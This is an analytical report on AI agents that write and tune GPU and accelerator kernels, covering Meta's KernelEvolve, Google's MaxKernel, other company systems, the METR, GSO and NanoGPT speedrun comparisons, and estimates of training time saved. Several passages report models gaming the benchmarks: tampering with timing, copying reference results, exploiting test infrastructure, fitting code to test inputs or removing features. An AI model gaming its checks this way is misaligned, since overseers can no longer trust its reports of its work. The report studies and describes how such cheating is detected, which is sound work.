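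Many of the missing kernels are for preprocessing rather than matrix multiplication. Ad-ranking models use more than 200 preprocessing operations, which turn raw data such as page IDs into numbers that a neural network can use. If MTIA lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta can't run the complete model on the chip and has to preprocess the data on separate CPU servers. The extra network traffic adds 10 to 20 ms, and Meta's limit for a request is 100 ms. With preprocessing on separate servers, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 ms, compared with 61 ms when the client did the preprocessing and contacted the MTIA servers directly.

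### How KernelEvolve searches

KernelEvolve stores every kernel it tries in a tree, in which each new version branches off from an earlier one. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. The system picks a promising kernel. It can always take the fastest, keep a varied population as AlphaEvolve does, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives less explored branches a turn.
2. A language model reads the kernel's error messages and profiler measurements and works out what is wrong or slow.
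3. The system looks up documents on that problem in a knowledge base.
4. A language model (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own) writes a new version, usually in Triton.
5. The system runs the new version on the target chip. Its score is its speedup over torch.compile, or zero if it is wrong.

The knowledge base matters most for MTIA, because public language models were not trained on code for it. The knowledge base holds more than 100 documents on the three platforms, including descriptions of MTIA's special instructions. Without these documents, the models write Triton code meant for GPUs, which fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong results. The system also stores past searches, so when an engineer asks for a kernel similar to an earlier one, the new search starts from the best existing version.

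KernelEvolve checks a kernel by comparing its output with PyTorch's on inputs of several sizes. The language model writes one file containing the kernel, the PyTorch version and the code that generates the test inputs. A separate program, which the model doesn't write, turns this file into tests. This protects the timer, but the model could still make the tests too easy because it writes the reference and the inputs. Meta's rules for the models forbid incomplete tests and kernels that only call a ready-made library.

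Meta's post describes the check as "bitwise accuracy", which would mean that every digit matches, but the paper describes the usual comparison within a tolerance. For one convolution, each output could differ from PyTorch's value y by up to 0.0001 + 0.0005 × |y|. This test is reasonable and much stricter than the one in the first KernelBench.

### Correct everywhere, faster in places

In a coverage test, KernelEvolve wrote kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of the H100, AMD's MI350 and MTIA v3. All 480 passed, but not all were fast. Among the six operations whose searches the paper shows, the cosine kernel reached 3.05x, two others stayed near 1x, and the kernel for adding two arrays improved only from 0.64x to 0.70x.

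KernelEvolve also passed all 250 KernelBench tasks. The post says the kernels were all faster than PyTorch, but the paper's evaluation discusses only their correctness.

The paper's most detailed example is a convolution that slides a filter along a user's history of events. At the size Meta uses in production, PyTorch's ordinary function took 0.342 ms on an H100 with 16-bit numbers. Reshaping the data and calling PyTorch's function for images, which uses faster NVIDIA kernels, cut the time to 0.241 ms. After 300 steps, KernelEvolve produced a kernel that took 0.149 ms, a 1.62x speedup over the better baseline. Both PyTorch versions launch extra kernels just to rearrange the data, and the generated version avoids most of that work.

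The same kernel ran at 0.49x on a much larger size that the search had not targeted. Meta therefore uses generated kernels only for sizes where they are faster, and otherwise falls back on PyTorch or the chip maker's library.

For several other kernels, the speedups in the paper's overview come from favorable cases:

| Operation | Speedup in the overview | Speedup under more typical or newer conditions |
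|---|---|---|
| Two multiplications in the Wukong ranking model | 4.0x | 2.2x to 2.3x with 40 or 48 features and large batches |
| Feedforward block in the InterFormer ranking model | 2.5x | 1.2x to 1.4x at large batch sizes |
| Cutting user histories to a maximum length | 9.8x | 1.4x to 2.0x when several features need cutting |
| Sorting numbers into bins | 9.3x on MTIA v2i | 2.3x to 3.1x on MTIA v3 |

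The feedforward block reaches its best speedups in batches of up to 256, but Meta's production models use batches of 1,024. The 9.8x speedup for cutting histories applies when all of them are already short enough. In that case, PyTorch still checks the features one by one, while the generated kernel checks them together. Meta's end-to-end test of this operation showed a 2x speedup, which is probably the most useful of the three figures.

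The largest speedup in the paper is 17x, for the backward pass of RMSNorm on MTIA.

### Throughput for whole models

Meta's gain of more than 25% in training throughput means that training on a fixed amount of data takes at least 20% less time. The gain came from several kernels on Meta's own MTIA chips, and the operations those kernels perform must have taken up at least a fifth of the original running time. Google reported a 1% saving in training time from the Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve tuned.

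Meta doesn't describe the baseline for this result, which makes it hard to interpret. If some operations had previously run on a CPU or in unoptimized code, a fairly ordinary kernel could have produced much of the gain. Meta also doesn't give the model's size or the number of chips. Still, the result is rare direct evidence that generated kernels can noticeably speed up a whole training job.

The 60% gain in inference throughput has a better baseline, because Andromeda, another ads model, ran on NVIDIA GPUs and already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. For throughput to rise by 60%, the operations that KernelEvolve sped up must have taken at least 37.5% of the original running time. That is plausible because ads models contain many custom operations that vendor libraries don't cover. A standard language model would probably gain less, because it spends more of its time in matrix multiplications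 that are already fast.

Meta says that KernelEvolve reduces weeks of expert work to hours. According to the paper, an agent occupied a chip for 8 to 12 minutes per kernel when writing and testing happened on the same machine. At that rate, the 300 steps for the convolution would take 40 to 60 hours if run one after another. Meta now sends the tests to a shared pool of chips, so that many searches can run at once and no chip sits idle while a model writes code. Meta's comparison seems to leave out the time engineers spend specifying a task and reviewing the result.

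### Google's MaxKernel

Google's agent for TPUs has good benchmark results, but Google has published no figures for a deployed system. *MaxKernel* tests the agent on the 50 tasks of JAXBench, using a TPU v6e. Seventeen tasks come from MaxText, a public library of model code, and the other 33 are KernelBench tasks rewritten for JAX. The agent wrote correct kernels for all 50, and 34 were faster than the XLA compiler's code.

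The geometric mean speedup was 1.62x, with slower kernels counted as 1x and the best of five runs used for each task. A typical single run averaged 1.39x.

For eight of the tasks, engineers had already written Pallas kernels. These averaged a 2.43x speedup over XLA, and MaxKernel's averaged 2.69x. The paper also gives averages of 2.02x and 2.32x, but its eight individual results yield the higher figures. MaxKernel did best on paged attention, which reads a model's stored keys and values from scattered blocks of memory. Its kernel reached 6.74x, compared with 2.41x for the engineers' kernel. On a version that handles texts of different lengths together, the engineers' kernel reached 4.65x and MaxKernel's reached 1.42x. MaxKernel averaged only 1.73x with a search strategy that dropped weak candidates early, so its small lead over the engineers depends on the search strategy.

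The baselines also seem to vary somewhat between the two papers. For that last operation, *JAXBench* reports 16.3x for the engineers' kernel on the same type of chip, so the input sizes or the software probably changed.

The Google team also tried MaxKernel on parts of recent models:

| Operation | Baseline | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | engineers' Pallas kernel | 3.127 ms | 2.856 ms | 1.09x |
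| Mamba-2 layer, forward | JAX | 0.211 ms | 0.192 ms | 1.10x |
| Gated delta network, forward | JAX | 17.09 ms | 10.47 ms | 1.63x |
| Gated delta network, forward and backward | JAX | 84.51 ms | 17.99 ms | 4.70x |
| DeepSeek-V4 sparse attention, reading the prompt | JAX | 27.08 ms | 3.449 ms | 7.85x |

MaxKernel gained 9% over an engineer-tuned kernel and up to 685% over plain JAX code. In the gated delta network, most of the time saved came from the backward pass. Subtracting the forward times from the totals leaves about 67 ms before and 7.5 ms after, a ninefold speedup. Backward passes had gained least in Sakana's tests, so a slow baseline probably accounts for much of this speedup. The paper describes the 4.70x as a "training step" speedup, but the times appear to cover only the gated delta network.

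MaxKernel also repaired a kernel that crashed or froze on some inputs, with almost no loss of speed. That repair would add little to its score on a benchmark that measures only speedups.

### Databricks, Together AI and LinkedIn

In September 2026, Databricks presented Proteus, an agent that writes separate kernels for the input sizes that occur in serving a language model (Li, Khudia and Jin, *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*). Together AI launched the Together Compiler on November 4, 2026. Cross (2026) reports in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that the compiler's agents try hundreds of kernels for a new model overnight. LinkedIn uses agents to write kernels for its open-source library, Liger Kernel, and for its own training jobs, according to a summary by ZenML (2026).

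The table sets their figures beside Meta's. All of them come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Hardware | Job | Scope | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | MTIA | training | whole ads model | not described | over 25% more throughput |
| Meta | NVIDIA GPUs | inference | whole ads model | torch.compile and vendor libraries | over 60% more throughput |
| LinkedIn | GPUs | training | whole jobs | earlier training code | 64.7% fewer GPU hours |
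| Together AI | AMD MI355X | inference | tokens per GPU | not named by Cross | up to 3.7x |
| Databricks | NVIDIA B200 | inference | single kernels | best kernels in vLLM | 1.8x to 5.2x |

LinkedIn's 64.7% saving is the largest for training, and would mean that the jobs ran about 2.8 times as fast on the same number of GPUs. But LinkedIn introduced torch.compile along with the generated kernels, and the compiler alone can speed up eager PyTorch considerably. The agents therefore contributed at most 64.7%, unless the compiler slowed the jobs down. For individual new kernels in Liger, LinkedIn reports speedups of 1.9x to 3.2x.

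Databricks compares its kernels with those in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. This baseline is relevant because many companies would otherwise use vLLM's kernels. The speedups of 1.8x to 5.2x apply to parts of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B model. In the one case that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the speedups were lower. For a step in the model's gated delta network, the baseline took 0.025 ms and the fastest generated kernel took 0.018 ms, a speedup of about 1.4x. The best speedups for particular input sizes were 1.5x and 1.6x. Databricks does not report how much faster the whole model ran.

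Checking the kernels was the bottleneck for the Databricks team, which had expected the search to be the hard part. One kernel seemed faster because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt, and another because it used a CUDA graph when the baseline did not. The team now times the kernel and the baseline in the same way, remeasures the winning kernels and keeps some input sizes secret. These checks need real GPUs, so a company can't speed them up just by generating more code.

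Together AI's 3.7x speedup covers complete serving, so it is more relevant to costs than a single kernel's speedup. But Cross doesn't name the model or the baseline, and no outsider has published a test. Code for a newly released model often has much room for improvement. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers at AMD and the company Embedded LLM tuned another new model, MiniMax M3, on the same type of chip. They raised output from 109.1 tokens per second per GPU on launch day to 342.4, a 3.14x speedup. If Together AI also started from launch-day code, its agents may have made the kind of improvements engineers usually make in the following weeks, only sooner.

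Together AI requires an engineer to approve every change before it goes into production. A faulty kernel in production could disrupt service for all its customers. The company aims to offer higher throughput within 24 hours of a new open model's release, but the approval step means the process isn't fully automatic.

AMD, which sells the MI355X, has its own agent, an earlier version of which was tested in KernelBenchX. *GEAK v4* presents a new version that can start from a running vLLM system, find the slow kernels and test replacements in that system. This avoids a common failure in the audits, where a kernel was faster by itself but didn't speed up the program around it.

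### New chips and missing operations

Meta's convolution shows how much the speedup depends on the available alternatives. The team searched for a kernel on each of five chips and compared it with both PyTorch versions, at the same production size:

| Chip | Speedup over the ordinary function | Speedup over the image function |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
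| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |

KernelEvolve's speedup on MTIA is about three times its speedup on the H100, mainly because the MTIA baseline was slower. NVIDIA has spent many years tuning its convolution library, whereas MTIA's software is much newer. The larger speedup therefore doesn't mean that KernelEvolve writes better kernels for MTIA.

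Large matrix multiplications leave little room for speedup, even on TPUs. *JAXBench* found that XLA already keeps the chip's matrix units busy, and that kernels written by engineers were no faster. Attention kernels, which spend more time moving data, sped up much more. MaxKernel's results follow the same pattern, with speedups of 1.03x for matrix multiplication and up to 6.74x for attention.

Such gains can shrink quickly as a chip's software improves. One of Meta's preprocessing operations replaces each ID with its position in a sorted list, or with zero if the ID isn't on the list. MTIA v2i lacked five of the PyTorch operations this needs, so PyTorch had to run part of the work on the CPU. For 10,000 inputs and a list of 10,000 IDs, PyTorch took 1.688 ms and the generated kernel took 0.523 ms, a 3.23x speedup. On MTIA v3, a faster chip that supports more of the operations, the times were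 0.063 ms and 0.048 ms, a 1.31x speedup.

The kernel for the older chip was also valuable because it let the whole operation run on MTIA. Once every operation in a model can run there, Meta no longer needs the separate CPU servers. A kernel that only matched PyTorch's speed would have had the same benefit. A speedup figure can't measure this benefit, because without the kernel there is no version on the chip to compare with.

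Experts also have too many kernels to write. If each of Meta's 200 preprocessing operations needed a new kernel, and each kernel took two to eight weeks, moving them to one new chip would take one engineer 8 to 31 years. Many of the operations are simple or already supported, so the real figure is lower, but Meta would have to repeat the work for each generation of chips. Companies would never assign an expert to most of these kernels. An agent that writes an adequate one in a day may therefore save more than an agent that makes cuBLAS 3% faster, especially if the missing kernel was delaying a whole model.

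### Whether agents replace compilers

A compiler such as torch.compile also generates kernels automatically, in seconds or minutes instead of hours, but its developers have to program every kind of optimization in advance. An agent can try an idea that no one has built into the compiler, such as a new algorithm or a layout that suits one input size.

PyTorch's developers are working on both approaches. They say traditional compilers translate a program into a fixed lower-level form before deciding which operations to fuse. Their agent system keeps the program in Python at this stage. One agent rewrites the code into groups of operations that could run together, and another records the input sizes for each group. Several agents then write and test Triton kernels in parallel, and a final agent reassembles the program and tests it as a whole.

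PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average speedup of 1.56x over torch.compile on the 100 single operations of KernelBench Level 1. The generated kernels reached 89% of the hardware limit on an H100. They were faster than the compiler's on 65 tasks. On the other 35, the compiler did at least as well, without the wait for a search. The comparison uses torch.compile's default setting, and a slower setting that tries more configurations might narrow the gap.

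The agents in these systems still depend on compilers. KernelAgent and KernelEvolve mostly write Triton code, which the Triton compiler turns into instructions for the chip. torch.compile can also include KernelEvolve's kernels in a larger program and optimize the code around them. KernelOPT, by Poddar and colleagues, starts from kernels that the compiler generates.

Meta's team wants to extend KernelEvolve to lower-level languages such as PTX, and expects language model agents to become general-purpose compilers. Costa and colleagues have shown that a language model can do part of the Triton compiler's work, though some of its kernels were slower. Correctness is a bigger obstacle than speed. Compilers have bugs too, but each of their transformations follows a rule that should hold for every valid program. A generated kernel is usually checked only by tests, and it may be fast at only a few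 sizes. Meta therefore uses PyTorch as the reference for its tests, and falls back to PyTorch or the vendor's library for every other size.

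## Tests in which AI systems speed up training code and whole programs

Company reports like Meta's seldom compare the AI system with an engineer given the same code and the same amount of time. Several tests make that comparison by having AI systems speed up whole programs. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. The gains are much smaller on code that experts have already tuned. In July 2026, METR's best agents sped up one such training program by about 1% before human work became the better value.

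### The effect of the starting code

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major Claude model. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a kernel task and a language model training task among Anthropic's internal AI research evaluations. In the training task, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on a CPU.

As with single kernels, slow starting code makes a large speedup easy. Suppose a program takes 60 minutes and spends 54 of them in a badly written loop. Making the loop 100 times as fast cuts the total to about 6.5 minutes, a 9.2x speedup. In production code, an engineer would probably have fixed that loop long ago. If the next-best idea saves 5% of the running time, an equally skilled agent that starts from the tuned program gets a speedup of only 1.05x.

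A human reference time helps with part of this problem. If an expert would need a day to get the same speedup from the same code, the agent has done a day's worth of expert work. But a company can't tell from the reference time how much faster its own training code could become. A small program on a CPU also lacks much of what makes large training runs hard to speed up, such as communication between thousands of chips.

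### METR's comparisons with people

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven research engineering tasks. People and AI agents get the same starting code, one to six H100s and a way to score their progress. One task is to speed up a kernel, and two early models had already beaten all nine human experts at it. Another is to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

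According to METR (2026), agents on RE-Bench did better than people when given little time and worse when given more. Agents try familiar optimizations quickly, while people make slower progress but keep finding new ones. A comparison that stops after a few hours therefore favors the agents.

In some RE-Bench runs, models tampered with the timing or copied reference results, much like the agents in NVIDIA's tests. METR has to find and discount these runs before comparing the models with people.

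By November 2026, the models were much stronger. METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

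Speeding up a program suits these models well, because tests can check the output and the speedup can be timed. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

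Matching the people METR tested is easier than beating specialists who have worked on one program for years, and it doesn't show how much AI helps a person who uses it. METR piloted a way to measure that help in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script.

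Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. METR calls this a 1.8x speedup, but the speedup is in people's working time, not the script's running time. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

### GSO: matching an expert's patch

*GSO* tests agents on real software instead of programs written for a test. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of ten codebases for changes that had made the software faster, and turned 102 of them into tasks. The agent gets a performance test and the code as it was before the expert's change, and has to write its own patch to make the code faster.

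To pass, a patch must give correct results and reach at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert cut a running time from 10 seconds to 2, a 5x speedup, the agent needs at least 4.75x, or about 2.1 seconds. A correct patch that took 2.5 seconds would fail, although it would make the program four times as fast. GSO's main score measures how often an agent matches an expert, and gives little information about the speedup from patches that fall short. GSO's leaderboard lets readers lower the threshold, down to 0%, where any correct patch counts.

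In the first tests, leading agents passed less than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. GSO's winter 2025 update reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, with Gemini 3 Pro second. The update attributes part of the progress to models exploring more before committing to an approach. Earlier models often patched a symptom or stuck with their first idea. The 25% score is a year old, and METR's November results suggest that newer models would do considerably better.

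Some patches passed without a real improvement. Shetty and Jain (2025) found models that exploited the test infrastructure, tuned their code to the test inputs or removed features to save time. Models also used memoization, which means saving a result and reusing it when the same input comes up again. This can be a good optimization in a program whose users often repeat a request, but in a benchmark it may save time only because the test repeats the same input.

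To detect these cases, Shetty and Jain give GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a description of what counts as cheating. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and the majority verdict stands. Voting reduces random mistakes, but not those GPT-5 makes because it consistently misjudges a certain kind of patch. The leaderboard shows a separate score that penalizes the exploits found this way.

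Honest patches can also get the wrong score. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues audited GSO and two similar benchmarks, partly by rerunning the experts' patches. They warn that unstable running times and each benchmark's scoring rules can distort the results. With a 95% threshold, a timing error of a few percent can cause a patch to fail even if it is as fast as the expert's. Chen and colleagues also point out that a leaderboard score doesn't show how many tasks at least one public submission has solved. For example, two agents that each solve 25% of the tasks may have solved the same ones or entirely different ones.

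### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of people and AI systems speeding up the same training program. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its prediction error on unseen web text falls to a set level. The program started from the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. Each record-setting run builds on the last, and the code for all of them is public.

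METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. There are two ways to achieve this, because

training time = number of steps × time per step

In each training step, the program processes a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights. Faster kernels shorten each step but leave the calculation the same, apart from rounding. A better training method lets the model learn as much in fewer steps. Suppose a run takes 2,000 steps of 50 ms each, or 100 seconds. Cutting either the number of steps or the time per step by 10% reduces the total to 90 seconds, and cutting both reduces it to 81.

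In Record 12, for example, the contributor made steps faster by switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention kernels, and gained 30%. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) that helps the model learn more from each step. The developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

The 31x therefore can't be compared directly with a kernel speedup. METR sorts the records by how original each idea was and which part of the program it changed, but doesn't calculate how much of the 31x came from faster steps.

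By METR's figures, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7x speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0x and new inventions for 1.6x. (Successive speedups multiply, and these give about 32x because of rounding.) An agent that started from the original 45-minute program could report a very large speedup without inventing anything.

By April 2026, four of the records credited an AI system alongside a person:

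| AI system | Main changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | how the GPUs share the work, and how signals skip layers of the network | faster steps and better learning |
| Locus | a fused kernel for calculating the prediction error | faster steps |
| Aster | better memory access in a kernel | faster steps |
| Station | a higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training | better learning, perhaps also faster steps |

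METR judged all four to be real improvements but none a deep idea. Recent human records were similar, so four examples are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug people had missed for months. It is unclear how closely people guided these systems, how much computing power the systems used or how many attempts failed.

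### What an agent achieves for the same money

Because of these gaps in the record, METR ran its own agents on the speedrun and compared their costs with those of people. Two of the most active contributors told METR how long their improvements had taken. Their answers suggest that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record and got a similar figure, but METR considers both estimates very uncertain.

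METR then calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The budget includes the cost of computing power for experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the total in most runs.

The six runs began from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. After METR had spent more than $10,000, the agents' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a 1.2% speedup, or about one second. By the same estimate, $10,000 of human work would produce a speedup of about 4%.

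GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were timing noise and disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. METR also estimates that the speedrun's maintainers would accept only about 70% of the changes made by the best models.

Running an agent twice may not double the gain. According to METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones again. People may find fewer improvements per dollar at first but take longer to run out of ideas.

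METR's set-up may have made the agents look too expensive, because they had constant access to 32 H100s and probably ran more experiments than necessary. METR expects that a better set-up would lower the cost but not raise the maximum speedup much. The figures also cover only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. But the models may have trained on the speedrun or seen later records, which would overstate how well they do on new problems.

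### Contests that count only training steps

A separate version of the nanogpt speedrun counts only training steps, so faster kernels don't help. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on this version for two weeks in May. They could change the optimizer, initial weights, schedules and some other training settings. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

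That is a reduction of 2%, which shortens training only if the new method makes each step less than about 2% longer. The search took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU hours, or 1.4 GPU hours per run. Saving 2% of a run that size saves less than two GPU minutes, so the method would have to be used in about 500,000 such runs to save as much GPU time as the search took, or in fewer runs if it also works for larger models.

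Prime Intellect repeated the contest with more models in August. This time the agents started from a weaker program that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record was 2,600. Fable 5 cut this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. One entry by GPT-5.5 reached 3,234, closing 8%. Prime Intellect's results suggest that METR's July figures, which don't include Fable 5, understate what the newest models can do. But Fable 5 didn't beat the record, and starting 690 steps behind it left far more room for improvement than METR's agents had.

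Fable made both kinds of change in a similar contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible on CIFAR, a collection of small pictures. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable's best program combined changes to the network with CUDA graphs and a fused optimizer, which shorten each step. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, a reduction of 7% to 14% that does not make any step faster. Each score is based on 200 runs, so a lucky run is much less likely to be mistaken for an improvement.

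## How much training time the gains save

A faster kernel shortens training only in proportion to the share of training time its operation takes up. Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares for several models in September 2026. They found that AI-generated kernels could plausibly speed up operations that took 16.1% of the time in a training step of a transformer with 14 billion weights. At the speedups the researchers had measured on KernelBench, better kernels would save about 1% of the step's time. Large distributed runs would probably save a slightly smaller share, because their chips also spend time exchanging data and recovering from failures. But 1% of a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is still a lot of computing power.

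### Where the time goes on one type of GPU

Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads on A100s, using 16-bit numbers, and sorted the kernels into groups. The group they call "already optimal" contains matrix multiplications from cuBLAS, FlashAttention, and convolutions from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. The addressable group contains operations on single numbers, normalization, softmax, sums and table lookups. Copying and rearranging arrays counts as overhead.

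| Model | Job | Tuned libraries | Addressable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | inference | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | inference | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DLRM, a recommender | training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | inference | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
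| DLRM, a recommender | inference | 37.4% | 58.2% |

The transformers' addressable shares are small because transformers consist mostly of matrix multiplication and attention, and engineers have spent years tuning kernels for both. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) puts matrix multiplication at more than 99% of the arithmetic in training Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. But the other operations take far more than 1% of the time, as in BERT.

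The share of training time that generated kernels can reduce also shrinks as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic in its matrix multiplications but only doubles the work in normalization and similar steps. In the 70-billion-weight model, four cuBLAS kernels took 82.8% of the time. The share open to generated kernels may therefore be smallest in the models that cost the most to train.

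In the other two models, a single kind of operation takes much of the time. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of an image network, took 44.5% of a ResNet-50 training step. Speeding it up by 1.235x, the median speedup among the successful KernelBench kernels, would save 8.5% of the step. One kernel that looks up table entries and adds them took 37.4% of a DLRM inference step.

The recommender's training figures are not quite consistent. Agarwal and colleagues write that table lookups and indexing took 49.5% of a DLRM training step, more than the whole addressable share of 41.9%. They may have counted some of the indexing as overhead.

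### The optimizer step

The optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights, does only a few operations per weight, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. In the Qwen profile it took 56 ms, or 18.2% of the step, and Agarwal and colleagues don't count it as addressable.

They explain the 56 ms by counting bytes. For each weight, the optimizer reads the old value, reads the gradient (which gives the direction and size of the adjustment) and writes the new value, at two bytes each:

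14.7 billion × 6 bytes ≈ 88 GB

At 1.5 TB per second, moving 88 GB takes 59 ms, slightly longer than the measured time. Agarwal and colleagues are nearly right to conclude that no kernel can beat that measured time. At the A100's peak of about 2 TB per second, the same traffic would take 44 ms, so a perfect kernel would save 12 ms, or 4% of this step. Real kernels would save less because they don't quite reach the peak.

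The six-byte count fits only the simplest optimizers. Adam, a common choice for language models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, which it has to read and write. Even at two bytes per number, this brings the total to 14 bytes per weight and the time to about 137 ms.

The optimizer's 18.2% share is also unusually high, because the profile used very little text per step. If 56 ms is 18.2% of the step, the whole step took about 308 ms. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so even an A100 running at its peak rate could process only about 1,100 tokens in that time. Large runs process far more per step. The optimizer takes the same time however many tokens the step contains, so with 100 times as many tokens its share would fall to about 0.2%, and the addressable share of the Qwen step would rise from 16.1% to about 20%.

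### The corrected estimate

To turn an addressable share into a saving, Agarwal and colleagues multiply it by two further numbers:

saving = addressable share × share of tasks with a faster kernel × (1 − 1/median speedup)

The estimate of training time saved could use either of two sets of measurements. The first was from KernelBench, where GPT-5.6 was assumed to beat the best PyTorch baseline on 37% of tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235x. The measured share was 39% (22 of 56), which hardly changes the result. The second was from 12 new tasks based on the operations in a recommender. GPT-5.6 won on five of these (41.7%), with a median speedup of 1.552x. Its best kernel ran 6.9 times as fast as the baseline because it looked up entries in eight tables at once and wrote them straight into one array.

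With the recommender rates, the last two factors come to 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 0.148. With the KernelBench rates, they come to 0.37 × (1 − 1/1.235) = 0.070. The choice of rates therefore changes the estimated saving by a factor of two:

| Model in training | Addressable share | Saving at recommender rates | Saving at KernelBench rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 16.1% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
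| DLRM | 41.9% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.3% | 8.2% | 3.9% |

The paper's 2.39% estimate for the transformer uses the recommender rates. Those rates come from table lookups and similar operations, which make up very little of a transformer, so 1.1% is the better estimate. It also agrees with the paper's summary, which gives a realistic gain of roughly 1% for transformers. With more text per step and an addressable share of 20%, the estimate rises to 1.4%. The paper gives no estimate for ResNet-50, and neither set of rates was measured on ResNet-50's main operations.

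Even the corrected figure is rough, because the formula counts tasks without accounting for how long each operation takes. In inference with DLRM, the recommender, making the one large lookup 1.552 times as fast would alone save 13%. If the generated kernel was slower than PyTorch on that lookup, most of the estimated 8.6% would disappear. Agarwal and colleagues don't say which happened.

Agarwal and colleagues also don't say whether the profiled models ran with torch.compile. If they ran in eager mode, torch.compile would save some of the addressable time without any AI-written kernels.

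The profiles cover one input shape per workload on a single type of GPU, which NVIDIA released in 2020. Arithmetic has sped up more than memory on newer chips, so operations limited by memory speed take a larger share of the running time. None of the profiles covers training on several machines.

An AMD result supports the finding that recommenders have more to gain. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that an agent at Meta cut an attention kernel from 32 ms to 14 ms, which raised a ranking model's training throughput by 25%. These figures imply that the kernel originally took about 36% of the training time. It was slow at first because it relied on an operation that AMD's chip handles badly.

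### Whether tuned matrix multiplication can still get faster

The 1.1% estimate assumes that nobody can speed up the kernels in the tuned libraries. Agarwal and colleagues identified these kernels by name and report no measurements of how close they came to the hardware limit. "Already optimal" therefore means only that a kernel comes from a good library, and it might still be possible to speed it up.

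AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini shows that the assumption can fail. Novikov and colleagues report that a new rule for choosing tile sizes made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A classification like the one used for the A100 profiles would probably have put that kernel in the optimal group and predicted no saving.

If all the tuned kernels in the Qwen training step ran 1.23 times as fast, the step would take 12% less time, about ten times the estimated saving from the addressable operations. But Google's result doesn't make that speedup likely. AlphaEvolve improved a custom TPU kernel whose tile sizes came from a rule, and that kernel took up about 5% of Gemini's training time. cuBLAS has many more users and has been tuned for many more years.

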